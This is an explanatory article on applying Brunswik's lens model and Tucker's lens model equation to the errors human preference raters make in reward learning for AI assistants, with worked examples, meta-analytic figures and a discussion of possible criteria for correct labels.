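# The lens model and the errors of human preference raters in reward learning

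## Preference ratings and the lens model

The lens model, a framework from the psychology of judgment, describes how people use imperfect signs to estimate something they cannot observe directly, such as tomorrow's weather or a patient's intelligence. It also separates the reasons their estimates go wrong. In reward learning from human preferences, people compare an AI system's responses, and their choices determine what later training reinforces.

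These people, called raters, make mistakes. Machine-learning researchers call wrong labels in training data "label noise", whatever their cause. The lens model separates these errors by cause. A rater may apply the same standards differently from one day to the next, consistently apply the wrong standards, or face two responses whose difference in quality nobody could detect by reading them. Each of these lowers a rater's accuracy, possibly by the same amount, but their effects on the resulting AI system may differ.

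### From a rater's choice to a trained system

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One response attributes the color to Rayleigh scattering and adds that air molecules scatter short, blue wavelengths of sunlight more than long ones. The other says only that light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff" and that it is "basically just physics". Lambert uses this pair in *Lecture 2* to show what a rater sees. The rater picks the first response, and the record of that choice (the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one) is a preference label.

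Some interfaces record how strongly a rater prefers one response to another. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, describes an eight-point scale from early work on Anthropic's assistant Claude, running from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. The developers still reduced each answer to a binary label before training. Lambert also points out that the chosen response is only preferred to the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

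Training requires a verdict on far more responses than people could ever read, so developers fit a reward model: a second model, usually a language model with a small addition that outputs one number, which learns from the labels to score any response to any prompt. The standard way to get from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. Write s(A) and s(B) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The model's prediction is then

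P(rater chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

When two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each a probability of one half of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the probability to about 73 percent, a two-point lead to 88 percent, and a five-point lead to more than 99 percent. The probabilities depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change them. To fit the reward model, developers adjust its parameters until the formula assigns high probability to the choices raters made. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is small when the chosen response has the higher score and large when it has the lower one.

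The formula makes an assumption about error, which Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) spell out in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. Each response has a fixed worth to the rater, but when comparing two responses, the rater perceives each worth plus a random error and picks the response with the larger sum. The errors are drawn independently from the same Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve). The difference between two such errors follows a logistic distribution, whose cumulative curve is the formula above. So a rater who on balance prefers A will still pick B often when the two are close in worth, and almost never when they are far apart.

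People also make mistakes on easy pairs, so Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, added a 10 percent chance that the rater answers at random, however large the gap in scores. This caps the predicted probability at 95 percent. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) instead drops the assumption that the disturbances have equal spread and lets the uncertainty vary from response to response. Both versions still model what a response is worth to the rater. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes in parentheses that the reward model approximates human preferences and that nobody observes the true reward. If every rater overvalues long answers, the model treats length as part of a response's worth and has no error term that could account for this bias.

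Developers also usually pool labels from many raters, and the pooled choices may not fit any set of scores. In an example from Dong and colleagues, two thirds of the pooled choices favor the first of three responses over the second, two thirds favor the second over the third, and two thirds favor the third over the first. Each of these preferences requires a positive score difference, but the three differences must sum to zero. Each rater's own choices could still be consistent. Disagreement between raters differs from error by one rater, though both produce labels that the reward model cannot reproduce.

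Once the reward model is trained, the raters are no longer needed. The system in training writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the system toward responses that score higher. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the full process in three parts: collecting preferences, training the reward model, and optimizing against it under a constraint. The constraint is a penalty that grows as the system's output probabilities move away from those of a reference copy, usually the system as it was before this stage. The penalty limits how far the system can move toward kinds of text that no rater compared.

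Christiano and colleagues first did this at scale with video. Their contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, typically taking three to five seconds per pair. About an hour of human feedback was enough to train a backflip, a behavior whose reward is hard to write by hand. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then applied the scheme to OpenAI's language model GPT-3, with about 40 contractors and a reward-model dataset covering 33,000 prompts. Raters preferred the output of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to that of the original GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and they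 did not claim to have captured human values in general.

### Brunswik's lens and the clinicians

The psychologist Egon Brunswik studied perception in the first half of the twentieth century. An observer cannot see an object's distance directly and has to judge it from cues, such as the size of the image on the retina or how clear the object looks, each of which can mislead. Brunswik thought psychologists should study how people manage with such uncertainty, and he drew the situation as a lens.

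Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, in *Brunswik’s Lens Model*, describe the modern version of the picture. On the left stands the criterion, the quantity that the judgment should track. On the right stands the judgment. Between them is a column of cues, the observable features from which the judge infers the criterion. Lines fan out from the criterion to the cues and converge again on the judgment, as rays do when they pass through glass. Each line on the left has a strength, which is how closely that cue really goes with the criterion, and each line on the right has one too, which is how heavily the judge relies on the cue. An arc over the top joins the two ends. It stands for achievement, the correlation between a person's judgments and the criterion over many cases. (Brunswik gets the credit for the idea, but Kaufmann and colleagues trace it to a sketch by a colleague, Fritz Heider. Brunswik's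 contribution was largely to make it something one could measure.)

In 1955, Kenneth Hammond, a student of Brunswik, applied the lens model from perception research to clinical psychologists. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes the study he used, which was by his student Todd. Ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from their results on the Rorschach inkblot test. The criterion was each patient's score on a standard IQ test. The median correlation between estimates and scores was 0.47.

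Hammond fit a regression, a weighted sum of cues, that predicted the IQ scores from the four most valid Rorschach cues. He then fit one for each clinician that predicted the clinician's estimates from the same four cues. The first regression reached a multiple correlation of 0.479, so even the best possible weights on those cues would barely have beaten the typical clinician, and much of the shortfall came from the limits of what the inkblots could reveal about IQ. The comparison is rough, since the clinicians were not confined to four cues, and their median rose to 0.64 when they could see the patients' verbal responses. The clinicians also differed in how they used the cues, as some relied on cues with no validity and others neglected valid ones.

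Hammond tested whether a weighted sum fairly described how the clinicians judged. He fitted a regression to each clinician's estimates for 39 patients and used it to predict the same clinician's estimates for the other 39. The median correlation between prediction and estimate was 0.85. He later regretted emphasizing regression so much, and wrote that the lens model does not require it. A regression can predict a person's judgments well even if the person does nothing like arithmetic.

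In a second study from Hammond's group, clinicians predicted how patients would respond to surgical anesthesia. The study had no criterion, meaning no objective measure of the outcome, so Hammond could only compare one clinician's cue weights with another's. This design, which models the judgments but not the outcome, became the more popular one. In what psychologists call policy capturing, they collect many decisions from one judge, regress the decisions on the cues, and read off the weights. Dhami and Mumpower illustrate it with a survey of 81 British judges, each of whom decided on bail in 41 hypothetical cases that varied in nine respects, including the seriousness of the offense and the defendant's ties to the community. Seven of the cases were duplicates, which let the researchers check whether each judge decided the same case the same way twice. Studies of this kind have typically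 found that people rely on about three cues, fewer than they have available, and that the weights they report differ from the weights their decisions reveal.

Policy capturing shows what a judge rewards, but not whether the judge is right to reward it, because that requires data on the left side of the lens. In studies that measured both sides, people did fairly well on the whole. A 2008 meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth found an average achievement of 0.56 across 249 studies.

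### The rater behind the lens

A rater who compares two AI responses is in much the same position as Todd's clinicians. The criterion is the quality the developer wants the label to record, for instance whether an explanation is correct. The cues are features of the responses, such as length, confident tone, technical vocabulary, headings, or an apology. The judgment is the rater's choice, which depends on how the two responses differ on each cue.

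In the blue-sky pair, a rater with no physics can still choose well. The first response names a mechanism and is specific about it, and specific explanations are right more often than vague ones. But a third response, which in equally polished prose put the color down to reflection from the oceans, would carry most of the same cues and be false. A rater who does know physics needs no such inference and can just see which response is right. So the lens model bears most heavily on answers that raters cannot easily check, such as long programs or medical advice. (What the criterion ought to be is a hard question of its own. If the developer only wants responses that raters like, their choices come close to being correct by definition.)

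A simpler pair of answers is enough to illustrate the three sources of error. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert has a rater compare the single word "Paris" with a longer answer, which adds that the city has supposedly been the capital since 987 and mentions the Eiffel Tower. The rater prefers the longer answer.

Now imagine that the same rater sees the same pair a week later and prefers the short one. This is inconsistency, the failure to apply one's own standards the same way each time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in two collections of human judgments, PRISM and PluriHarms, demographic, psychological and behavioral traits barely predicted how inconsistent an annotator was. Inconsistency depended more on how the person and the subject matter interacted. This is a reason to doubt that a few careless people are to blame, and it makes inconsistency difficult to screen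 out in advance.

Suppose instead that the rater always picks the longer answer because its detail makes it seem more knowledgeable. This rater will reject the short answer even when the date in the longer one is wrong and the short one is therefore more accurate. The rater is perfectly consistent but gives detail more weight than its actual correlation with accuracy warrants. Raters can also give tone too much weight. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, cite earlier research in which people judged assertive responses to be more factual than they were.

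The third source of error is the unpredictability of the task, which limits even a faultless rater. Suppose two versions of the long answer are identical except that one gives the year 987 and the other gives a different year. Their length, tone and format are the same, so a rater who weighted every cue ideally and consistently would still be right only half the time without a history book. This unpredictability depends on the information available to the rater. Allowing raters to look things up adds a cue that makes the same pair easy to judge.

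*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which draws on psychometrics, divides labeling errors differently from the lens model. It splits them into the difficulty of the item, the stable tendencies of the individual annotator, and noise that varies from session to session. The session noise is close to inconsistency in the lens model, but the other two categories don't match the model's divisions. If all raters overvalue length to the same degree, they share the same error on a given item, so it counts as item difficulty, together with errors that no reader could have avoided. Separating these two kinds of error requires measuring the cues and having a criterion to check them against.

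### How far the lens model has reached preference data

In the machine-learning literature up to early December 2026, no study appears to carry out the full division, with both sides of the lens, on human preference labels. A psychology journal may have published one that machine-learning researchers do not cite.

Chen and colleagues come closest to a lens model analysis of preference ratings. They used PRISM, a public dataset in which participants asked several language models the same question at once and rated each response from 1 to 100. Their analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 responses from 21 models. They computed twelve features from the text of each response and regressed the ratings on them, comparing only responses to the same prompt. This method is policy capturing, and they call it that. Length had the largest weight. A response one standard deviation longer than the others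 to the same prompt was rated about 5.6 points higher, with the other features held constant.

Their analysis does not settle whether raters gave length too much weight. Participants did perceive longer responses as more factual and informative, but this only compares one of the raters' opinions with another. Nobody had checked the responses for accuracy, so the left side of the lens, the relation between length and accuracy, is unknown. Preferring longer responses could be an error or a reasonable use of length as a sign of thoroughness.

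Other studies apply the lens model to AI judges. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) examines whether language models weight the same cues as organizations do, in the same direction and to the same degree. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) had language models judge whether German texts came from a person or an AI, a question with a known answer for every text. Simple classifiers based on word sequences separated the two kinds well, but the models' answers often ranked the texts in reverse. In lens-model terms, the task was predictable and the judge misused the cues. This matters for reward learning because many newer teams take their preference labels from AI systems instead of people. Human raters are harder to study this way, because Laubrock could record a language model's internal states, whereas researchers have to infer the cues a person used from the judgments alone.

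## The lens model equation and its form for pairwise choices

Hammond had one regression for his patients' IQ scores and another for each clinician's estimates, but no formula connecting the two until his group published one in 1964. The psychometrician Ledyard Tucker recast it the same year in the form researchers still use. Tucker's equation splits a judge's achievement into terms for the judge and a term for the task. It applies to scores for single items, but reward models learn from choices between two responses, so the equation must be adapted in a second step.

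### Two regressions and one equation

Suppose a rater scores several hundred AI responses for accuracy, and a panel of specialists then establishes how accurate each response really is. Researchers measure the same k cues in every response, X_1 to X_k, such as its length and the number of specific claims in it. They standardize all the variables, so that each has a mean of zero and a variance of one. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, write the two regressions in essentially this way:

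Criterion: Y_e = b_e1·X_1 + … + b_ek·X_k + ε_e

Judgment: Y_s = b_s1·X_1 + … + b_sk·X_k + ε_s

The subscript e stands for the environment (the task's side of the lens) and s for the subject, here the rater. The weights in the first line are those that best predict the criterion, and the weights in the second are those that best reproduce the rater's scores. Each weighted sum of cues is a prediction, Ŷ_e or Ŷ_s, and each ε is a residual, the part that the cues leave unexplained. All five terms of the equation are correlations among these quantities:

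- achievement, r_a, between the criterion Y_e and the judgment Y_s
- task predictability, R_e, between the criterion and its prediction Ŷ_e
- consistency, R_s, between the judgment and its prediction Ŷ_s
- matching, G, between the two predictions
- the residual correlation, C, between the two residuals

Because the variables have unit variance, achievement is simply the covariance of Y_e and Y_s. Writing each of them as prediction plus residual turns it into four covariances:

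r_a = cov(Ŷ_e, Ŷ_s) + cov(Ŷ_e, ε_s) + cov(ε_e, Ŷ_s) + cov(ε_e, ε_s)

The middle two are zero. A least-squares regression leaves a residual that is uncorrelated with every cue in the regression, since otherwise changing a cue's weight would improve the fit. Each prediction is a weighted sum of those cues, so it is uncorrelated with both residuals. This step requires both regressions to use the same cues.

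The other two covariances need standard deviations, because a covariance equals a correlation times the two standard deviations. The covariance of Y_e with its own prediction is just the variance of the prediction. Dividing by the prediction's standard deviation turns this covariance into the correlation R_e, and what remains after the division is the standard deviation itself. So Ŷ_e has standard deviation R_e, Ŷ_s has standard deviation R_s, and the first covariance is G·R_e·R_s. Of the criterion's total variance of one, the prediction accounts for R_e² and the residual for 1 − R_e². The last covariance is therefore C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²), and the sum is Tucker's equation:

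r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

The equation is an identity, so it holds for any set of scores to which someone has fitted the two regressions, and no variable has to be normally distributed. The terms can be misinterpreted, however, because their meaning depends on which cues the researchers measured. If they add a cue to both regressions, R_e, R_s, G and C may all change, but achievement stays the same because it depends only on the scores and the right answers.

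### What each term picks up

Matching (G) compares the weights that predict accuracy with the rater's weights. Suppose there are two uncorrelated cues, length and specific claims. Specific claims predict accuracy with a weight of 0.6 and length with a weight of 0.2, while the rater gives specific claims 0.2 and length 0.6. For uncorrelated cues, G is the sum of the products of the paired weights, divided by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared weights. Here that is 0.24 divided by 0.40, or 0.6.

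If length and specific claims instead had a correlation of 0.8 with each other, the same weights would produce a G of about 0.95. A response high on one cue would usually be high on the other, so it would hardly matter which one the rater relied on. G can therefore be high even when the weights are wrong, as long as their errors do little harm on the responses in the sample. Karelaia and Hogarth credit an early study of the mathematics of matching, Castellan's *Comments on the “Lens Model” Equation and Analysis of Multiple-Cue Judgment Tasks* (1973), with showing that mathematical constraints limit how G can be interpreted. They found little sign of the problem in their own data, perhaps because so many experimenters had used uncorrelated cues.

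The name "consistency" is slightly misleading for R_s, which falls when a rater applies the same weights unevenly but also when a rater steadily follows a rule that the regression cannot represent. For example, a rater who always marks down responses that open with flattery will look inconsistent if nobody measured flattery. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, define consistency both as how reliably a judge reaches the same decision from the same information and as the multiple correlation of the cues with the judgments. The correlation measures this reliability only if the cue list is complete and a weighted sum describes the judge well.

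Task predictability, R_e, also depends on the cue list. It is the highest achievement a rater can reach using a weighted sum of the measured cues. A rater who consults a reference book or knows the answer can exceed it.

C reflects that extra success. Karelaia and Hogarth write that C can differ from zero because the researchers left out a variable or because the judge used cues in a nonlinear way. As an example of the first, suppose a response recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, a rater with medical training notices, and the researchers did not measure dose errors as a cue. The response is less accurate than its cues predict, and the rater's score is lower than the rater's usual weights predict. Enough such cases make C positive. C can also be positive if both accuracy and the rater's scores rise with length up to a page and then decline, because the linear models on both sides of the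 lens miss the same curve.

C can also be negative, for instance when a rater rewards invented citations that the researchers didn't measure. C can be zero even when a rater uses unmeasured cues. A rater who scores a response higher for a friendly greeting, which is unrelated to the response's accuracy, lowers R_s but doesn't change C.

The two square roots limit C's contribution to achievement. With R_e and R_s both at 0.8, each root is 0.6, so a C of 0.5 adds only 0.18.

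### From a correlation to a choice

Hogarth and Karelaia (2006), in *On heuristic and linear models of judgment*, worked out how often a judge with a given achievement picks the better of two options. They wanted to compare judges whose choices resemble a weighted sum against simple rules of thumb, which researchers usually score by percentage correct. In their example, an employer chooses between two job candidates and is right if the one chosen later performs better.

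The same reasoning applies to two responses, A and B. Call the difference in their true quality d_e and the difference in the rater's impressions of them d_s. The rater picks the response that made the better impression, so the choice is right whenever d_e and d_s have the same sign. Now assume that quality and impression follow a bivariate normal distribution (both are bell-shaped, and so is any weighted sum of them) with correlation r_a, and that A and B are independent draws from it. Then each difference has a variance of 2, their covariance is 2r_a, and their correlation is again r_a. Hogarth and Karelaia leave the probability of matching signs as a double integral. It has a simple closed form, with the arcsine in radians:

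Pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r_a)/π

The arcsine can be derived geometrically. If both differences are scaled to unit variance, d_s can be written as r_a·d_e + √(1 − r_a²)·z, where z is independent noise. A plot of d_e against z is then a cloud of pairs that is equally dense in every direction. One line through its center separates the pairs in which A is better from those in which B is better, and another separates the pairs in which the rater picks A from those in which the rater picks B. The rater's mistakes lie in the two wedges between these lines. The angle between the lines has a cosine of r_a, and the wedges' share of the cloud is that angle divided by π. As achievement rises from zero to one, the angle shrinks from a right angle to zero, and the share of wrong choices falls from half to none.

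Hogarth and Karelaia's tabulated figures agree with the formula. Choosing by a cue that correlates 0.8 with the criterion gives the better option 80 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for a cue that correlates 0.5.

These percentages are averages over easy and hard pairs. Under the same assumptions, a rater with an achievement of 0.512 chooses correctly 54 percent of the time when the responses differ in quality by a quarter of a standard deviation, 66 percent when they differ by one standard deviation, and 90 percent when they differ by three.

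Hogarth and Karelaia assume that criterion and judgment are both linear in the cues, and that the errors are normal with constant spread and independent of the cues and of each other. Independence between the errors sets C to zero, but the arcsine step needs only r_a, however it arises. They leave skewed distributions, fat tails and correlated errors to later work. Skew alone may matter less than it seems, because a choice depends only on which response ranks higher. If order-preserving transformations of the two scales make quality and impression jointly normal, the formula holds for the correlation between the transformed scales.

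Pairs of responses to the same prompt raise other difficulties. First, a rater can achieve a high correlation using knowledge that doesn't help them choose between the two responses. Suppose half the variance in quality, and half the variance in a rater's scores, comes from differences between prompts, because some questions are hard and nearly every answer to them is poor. The rater's scores track these prompt differences perfectly, but among responses to the same prompt they correlate only 0.2 with quality. Overall achievement is then 0.6, which the formula converts to about 70 percent accuracy. But because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, actual accuracy is 56 percent. Researchers can avoid this mistake by estimating every term from differences between responses to the same prompt, as Chen and colleagues did on the judgment side.

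The two responses also often come from the same AI system and resemble each other closely. Correlations tend to shrink when the range of quality is narrow, so achievement computed on a varied collection of responses will overstate accuracy on similar ones. Some developers deliberately choose pairs that are similar or different, so their pairs aren't a random sample. Reading two responses side by side can also change the judgment. If one response dates an event to 987 and the other to 978, the disagreement may prompt a rater to check a date they wouldn't have questioned in either response alone. When the criterion is just "correct" or "incorrect", quality is not normally distributed, and many pairs contain no better response.

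The formula is useful mainly for rough estimates. Researchers who have real pairs with known right answers should count the correct choices directly.

### The same accuracy from different errors

The first row of the table describes a rater whose matching, consistency and task predictability are all 0.8, with C at zero. Achievement is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.512, and pairwise accuracy is about 67 percent. The next four rows show the effect of removing one or two of the faults, and the last three describe quite different situations with the same achievement as the first.

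| Situation | G | R_s | R_e | r_a | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms imperfect | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.512 | 67.1% |
| Perfect matching | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 72.1% |
| Perfect consistency | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 72.1% |
| Perfectly predictable task | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.64 | 72.1% |
| Perfect matching and consistency | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 79.5% |
| Right weights, erratic rater | 1 | 0.64 | 0.8 | 0.512 | 67.1% |
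| Wrong weights, steady rater | 0.64 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.512 | 67.1% |
| Faultless rater, harder task | 1 | 1 | 0.512 | 0.512 | 67.1% |

A developer who knows only that raters are right 67 percent of the time can't tell which of the four rows with that figure applies. If accuracy rose to 72 percent, the developer couldn't tell which fault had been corrected, because the equation multiplies the three terms and an increase in any of them could produce the same rise. More labels of the same kind would only make the 67 percent estimate more precise. To separate the terms, a researcher needs measured cues and a criterion, and usually repeated ratings as well.

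The table also shows that improvements help more when they come together. Repairing one of the rater's two faults adds 5 points, and repairing the second adds more than 7. Even then, a fifth of the choices remain wrong. Better instructions or more careful raters cannot remove these errors, though better information might. (A researcher who merely adds a cue to the regressions may raise R_e without making anyone more accurate.)

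Percentage correct weights all mistakes equally, so Hogarth and Karelaia also computed a loss that grows with the square of the quality gap between the two options. With perfect matching and consistency, the rater in the first row would make 38 percent fewer mistakes, but the loss would fall by about 72 percent, because most of the remaining mistakes would involve pairs that are nearly equal in quality. A developer who cares mainly about avoiding bad mistakes should value the improvement more than one who cares about the number of correct labels.

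### Typical values

A value of 0.8 for each term is close to what psychologists have found on average. For a 2007 working paper, Karelaia and Hogarth searched some 200 published and unpublished works and kept the 78 that reported all or nearly all of the lens model statistics. These dated from 1954 to 2006 and covered 259 task environments, each a specific task under specific conditions. On average, 19 people took part in each environment and made 88 judgments each. The studies included almost 320,000 judgments in total. The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 environments from 86 papers, so its averages can differ slightly. All the figures in the next table come from the working paper.

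| Environments (number) | r_a | G | R_e | R_s | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (259) | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Two cues (69) | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Three cues (90) | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| More than three cues (97) | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.08 |
| Repeated trials for learning (186) | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| No such trials (67) | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.09 |
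| Novices (200) | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| Some training (29) | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| Experts (27) | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

Putting the averages in the first row into the equation gives an achievement of about 0.53, but the average achievement was 0.55. The product of matching, predictability and consistency is 0.512, and the C term adds about 0.02. The equation holds within each environment, but an average of products differs from a product of averages when the terms vary together, and here matching and consistency had a correlation of 0.42 across environments. It would therefore be a mistake to treat a result calculated from published averages as the achievement of a typical rater.

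The average C is also somewhat suspect. Many experimental papers reported no value for C, and Karelaia and Hogarth entered zero for them. They considered this reasonable when the researchers had generated the right answers from the cues, but assuming zero is much less reasonable for a rater reading free text.

Matching ranged from about zero to one across environments. Its median of 0.91 was well above its mean, so a minority of poorly matched groups pulled the average down. Each data point was a group average, so the data don't show differences between individuals. Hogarth and Karelaia converted an earlier version of the database (252 environments) to choices and estimated that the average judge chose correctly about 70 percent of the time. They could compare individuals in only two papers, which covered four tasks in total. Within each task, the gap between the most and least accurate individuals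 was between 24 and 31 percentage points.

Kaufmann and Athanasou (2009), in *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation*, found a lower mean achievement of 0.42 across 29 studies with 1,032 people and 43 tasks. The mean was 0.22 for psychology tasks and 0.58 for a mixed group of other professional fields. By the arcsine formula, an achievement of 0.42 corresponds to 64 percent of pairs ordered correctly, compared with 68 or 69 percent for 0.55.

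Much of the gap between the two meta-analyses probably comes from learning experiments, in which people practice a task over many trials, often with feedback. These experiments make up most of Karelaia and Hogarth's database. In the environments without repeated trials for learning, Karelaia and Hogarth's mean was 0.44, close to Kaufmann and Athanasou's figure. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann excluded studies with feedback or practice and found 0.39. Preference raters seldom find out whether a choice was right, so the lower figures are a better guide to their performance.

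Kaufmann and colleagues also corrected their averages for measurement error and other artifacts of study design, which raised achievement to 0.45 and consistency from 0.77 to 0.85. This is sensible for most purposes in psychology, but part of the correction for judges relies on how well each person's repeated judgments agree, so it removes some of the inconsistency that the lens model is meant to reveal. A reward model learns from the labels that raters actually gave, so the uncorrected figures are the relevant ones here.

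The average G, which measures matching, was 0.88 with two or three cues and 0.71 with more than three, while consistency hardly changed. With more cues, people seem to have more trouble finding the right rule but to apply the rule they use about as consistently. A page of AI-written text offers far more than three cues, which is a reason to expect preference raters to weight cues wrongly.

A more encouraging result in the same data comes from judges who had to find the cues themselves, as a rater reading a response does. In most of the experiments, the researchers instead gave people the cue values directly, for instance as numbers on a sheet. With more than three cues, the judges who found their own reached an achievement of 0.62, against 0.46 for the others. They matched the task better (0.80 against 0.67) but were less consistent (0.75 against 0.83). The comparison covers 27 environments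 in one group and 67 in the other, and the tasks differed in other ways.

In field studies, people seem to be more consistent where the task is more predictable. The correlation between consistency and task predictability was 0.52 across 45 field environments, although it was close to zero over the whole database. The two are separate factors in the equation, but one can still influence the other. If the link holds for preference ratings, giving raters better information could make them more consistent as well as raising the limit on their accuracy.

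Experts had lower average achievement than novices (0.49 against 0.56), though the difference was not statistically significant in the working paper. Kaufmann and colleagues cite the published version as finding a negative relation between expertise and achievement. The experts' tasks were also less predictable. After allowing for this and for C, Karelaia and Hogarth found no effect of expertise on achievement or matching, but experts applied their own rules more consistently. The later meta-analysis shows a similar pattern, with uncorrected consistency of 0.83 for experts and 0.71 for students, and matching of 0.57 and 0.69. Only one of its studies compared the two groups on the same tasks, so the differences may partly reflect the kind of work experts do. The experts included three pathologists whose assessments of biopsy slides did not correlate with how long the patients lived, and weather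 forecasters whose temperature predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual temperatures.

These averages suggest that a developer who hires specialists as raters would get steadier labels but not better-weighted cues. The averages may still understate what specialists know. The experts' average C of 0.17 is the highest in the table, and it contributes about 0.06 of their 0.49 achievement, compared with about 0.01 for novices. Some of that contribution probably comes from valid knowledge that the cues did not cover. A physician uses this kind of knowledge to spot a wrong dose in an otherwise polished answer.

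## What counts as the right answer in preference data

Most preference datasets record which response a rater chose but not which one was better. Without that criterion, researchers can still use policy capturing to estimate the rater's cue weights and consistency (R_s). Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory*, point out that achievement and matching do not apply to this single-judge analysis. Task predictability and the residual correlation cannot be calculated either, since both depend on regressing the criterion on the cues.

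Consistency sets only an upper limit on achievement. If C is zero, achievement cannot exceed R_s, however "better" is defined. A rater with an R_s of 0.64 therefore picks the better response at most 72 percent of the time, and could be right only half the time.

Psychologists often work without a criterion, and Dhami and Mumpower relay a list of reasons that fits preference data fairly well. There may be no definitive answer, as when a rater compares two poems. Ethics or law may prevent researchers from collecting the answer, or it may arrive only after the study ends. The cases may also be hypothetical, like a prompt that a rater invents. Karelaia and Hogarth excluded studies without criterion data from their meta-analysis, so their average matching of 0.81 comes only from tasks that had a criterion.

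### Six possible criteria

A developer who wants the missing terms has to choose a criterion, and the choice determines what counts as an error.

The right answer is clearest in mathematics and programming. A program passes its tests or fails them, so a rater errs by preferring a wrong response to a right one. If both responses are right, or both are wrong, there is no correct choice. This criterion ignores everything but correctness, so a rater who prefers a lucid explanation with a slip in its last line to a correct but unreadable one has made an error, though some users would agree with the rater. Tests can also miss faults. Developers can train directly on an automatic check where one exists, so this criterion is easiest to obtain where they need raters least. It may be most useful for calibration, in which researchers estimate a rater's cue weights on problems with known answers. Those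 results might not carry over to other subjects, because a confident tone could correlate with correctness in algebra but not in medicine.

For medicine, the obvious substitute is an expert's judgment. Error then means disagreeing with the expert, so the expert's own inconsistency affects the measurement. Suppose the expert's consistency is 0.83, the average for experts in Karelaia and Hogarth's data, and a rater with exactly the same cue weights has a consistency of 0.8. If C is zero, their judgments correlate 0.66, and the rater appears to be wrong on 27 percent of pairs. Averaging several experts' judgments can reduce the inconsistency. Doherty and colleagues describe a study in which 16 insurance managers judged 200 job applicants. The managers' individual consistency ranged from 0.45 to 0.70, but their averaged judgments had a consistency of 0.74. Averaging cannot remove a mistake that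 a whole profession shares, however. If researchers had used the three pathologists' biopsy assessments as their criterion, a rater who predicted survival correctly would have appeared to be wrong.

The majority vote of raters is an easier standard to obtain, but it has the same weakness in a worse form. The steady rater with wrong weights from the earlier table is right on 67 percent of pairs. In a crowd of such raters who all share those weights, each agrees with the majority every time, so measured accuracy is 100 percent. The erratic raters with the right weights are also right on 67 percent of pairs, but in a large crowd of them, each agrees with the majority on only about 72 percent. So when raters share their cue weights, a majority criterion measures only consistency, and a rater who avoids a mistake the others share gets a lower score for it.

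Treating the majority's answer as correct also counts minority tastes as errors, although most disagreement in preference data may not be error. Many datasets do not let researchers examine this disagreement. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) point out in *Position* that the major public preference datasets either have a single annotator per item or merge several answers into one label. HelpSteer2 at first included only the mean of five annotators' scores and later added the individual ones.

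Developers can instead write down what they want. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, and a rater then errs by choosing the response that fits the rules less well. OpenAI compared people's rankings of responses with those of a model prompted to apply the Model Spec, and found that they agreed about 80 percent of the time. The remaining 20 percent is hard to interpret because it could include carelessness, principled disagreement with the rules, and different readings of their wording. OpenAI acknowledges, for example, that a statement about fulfilling requests from any point on the opinion spectrum can lead to different rankings. The model that applied the rules had also learned from earlier human preference data, which OpenAI thinks likely influenced its interpretation, so a bias in old labels could carry over into the standard for judging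 new ones. *Our approach to the Model Spec* also describes substantial changes since the first version in 2024, so a label that was correct under one version can be wrong under a later one.

A more personal criterion is what the rater would choose on reflection, which makes an error a choice the rater would take back. Asking raters what matters to them is an unreliable way to find this out, because people describe their own standards badly. In a study of faculty salaries that Doherty and colleagues recount, 40 judges stated how much weight they gave each factor. For every judge, weights estimated from their decisions predicted their other decisions better than the stated weights did. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) finds a similar gap among 50 professionals who chose which of two emails they would rather have an AI system draft. The effort of writing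 the email predicted their choices, but its urgency hardly did.

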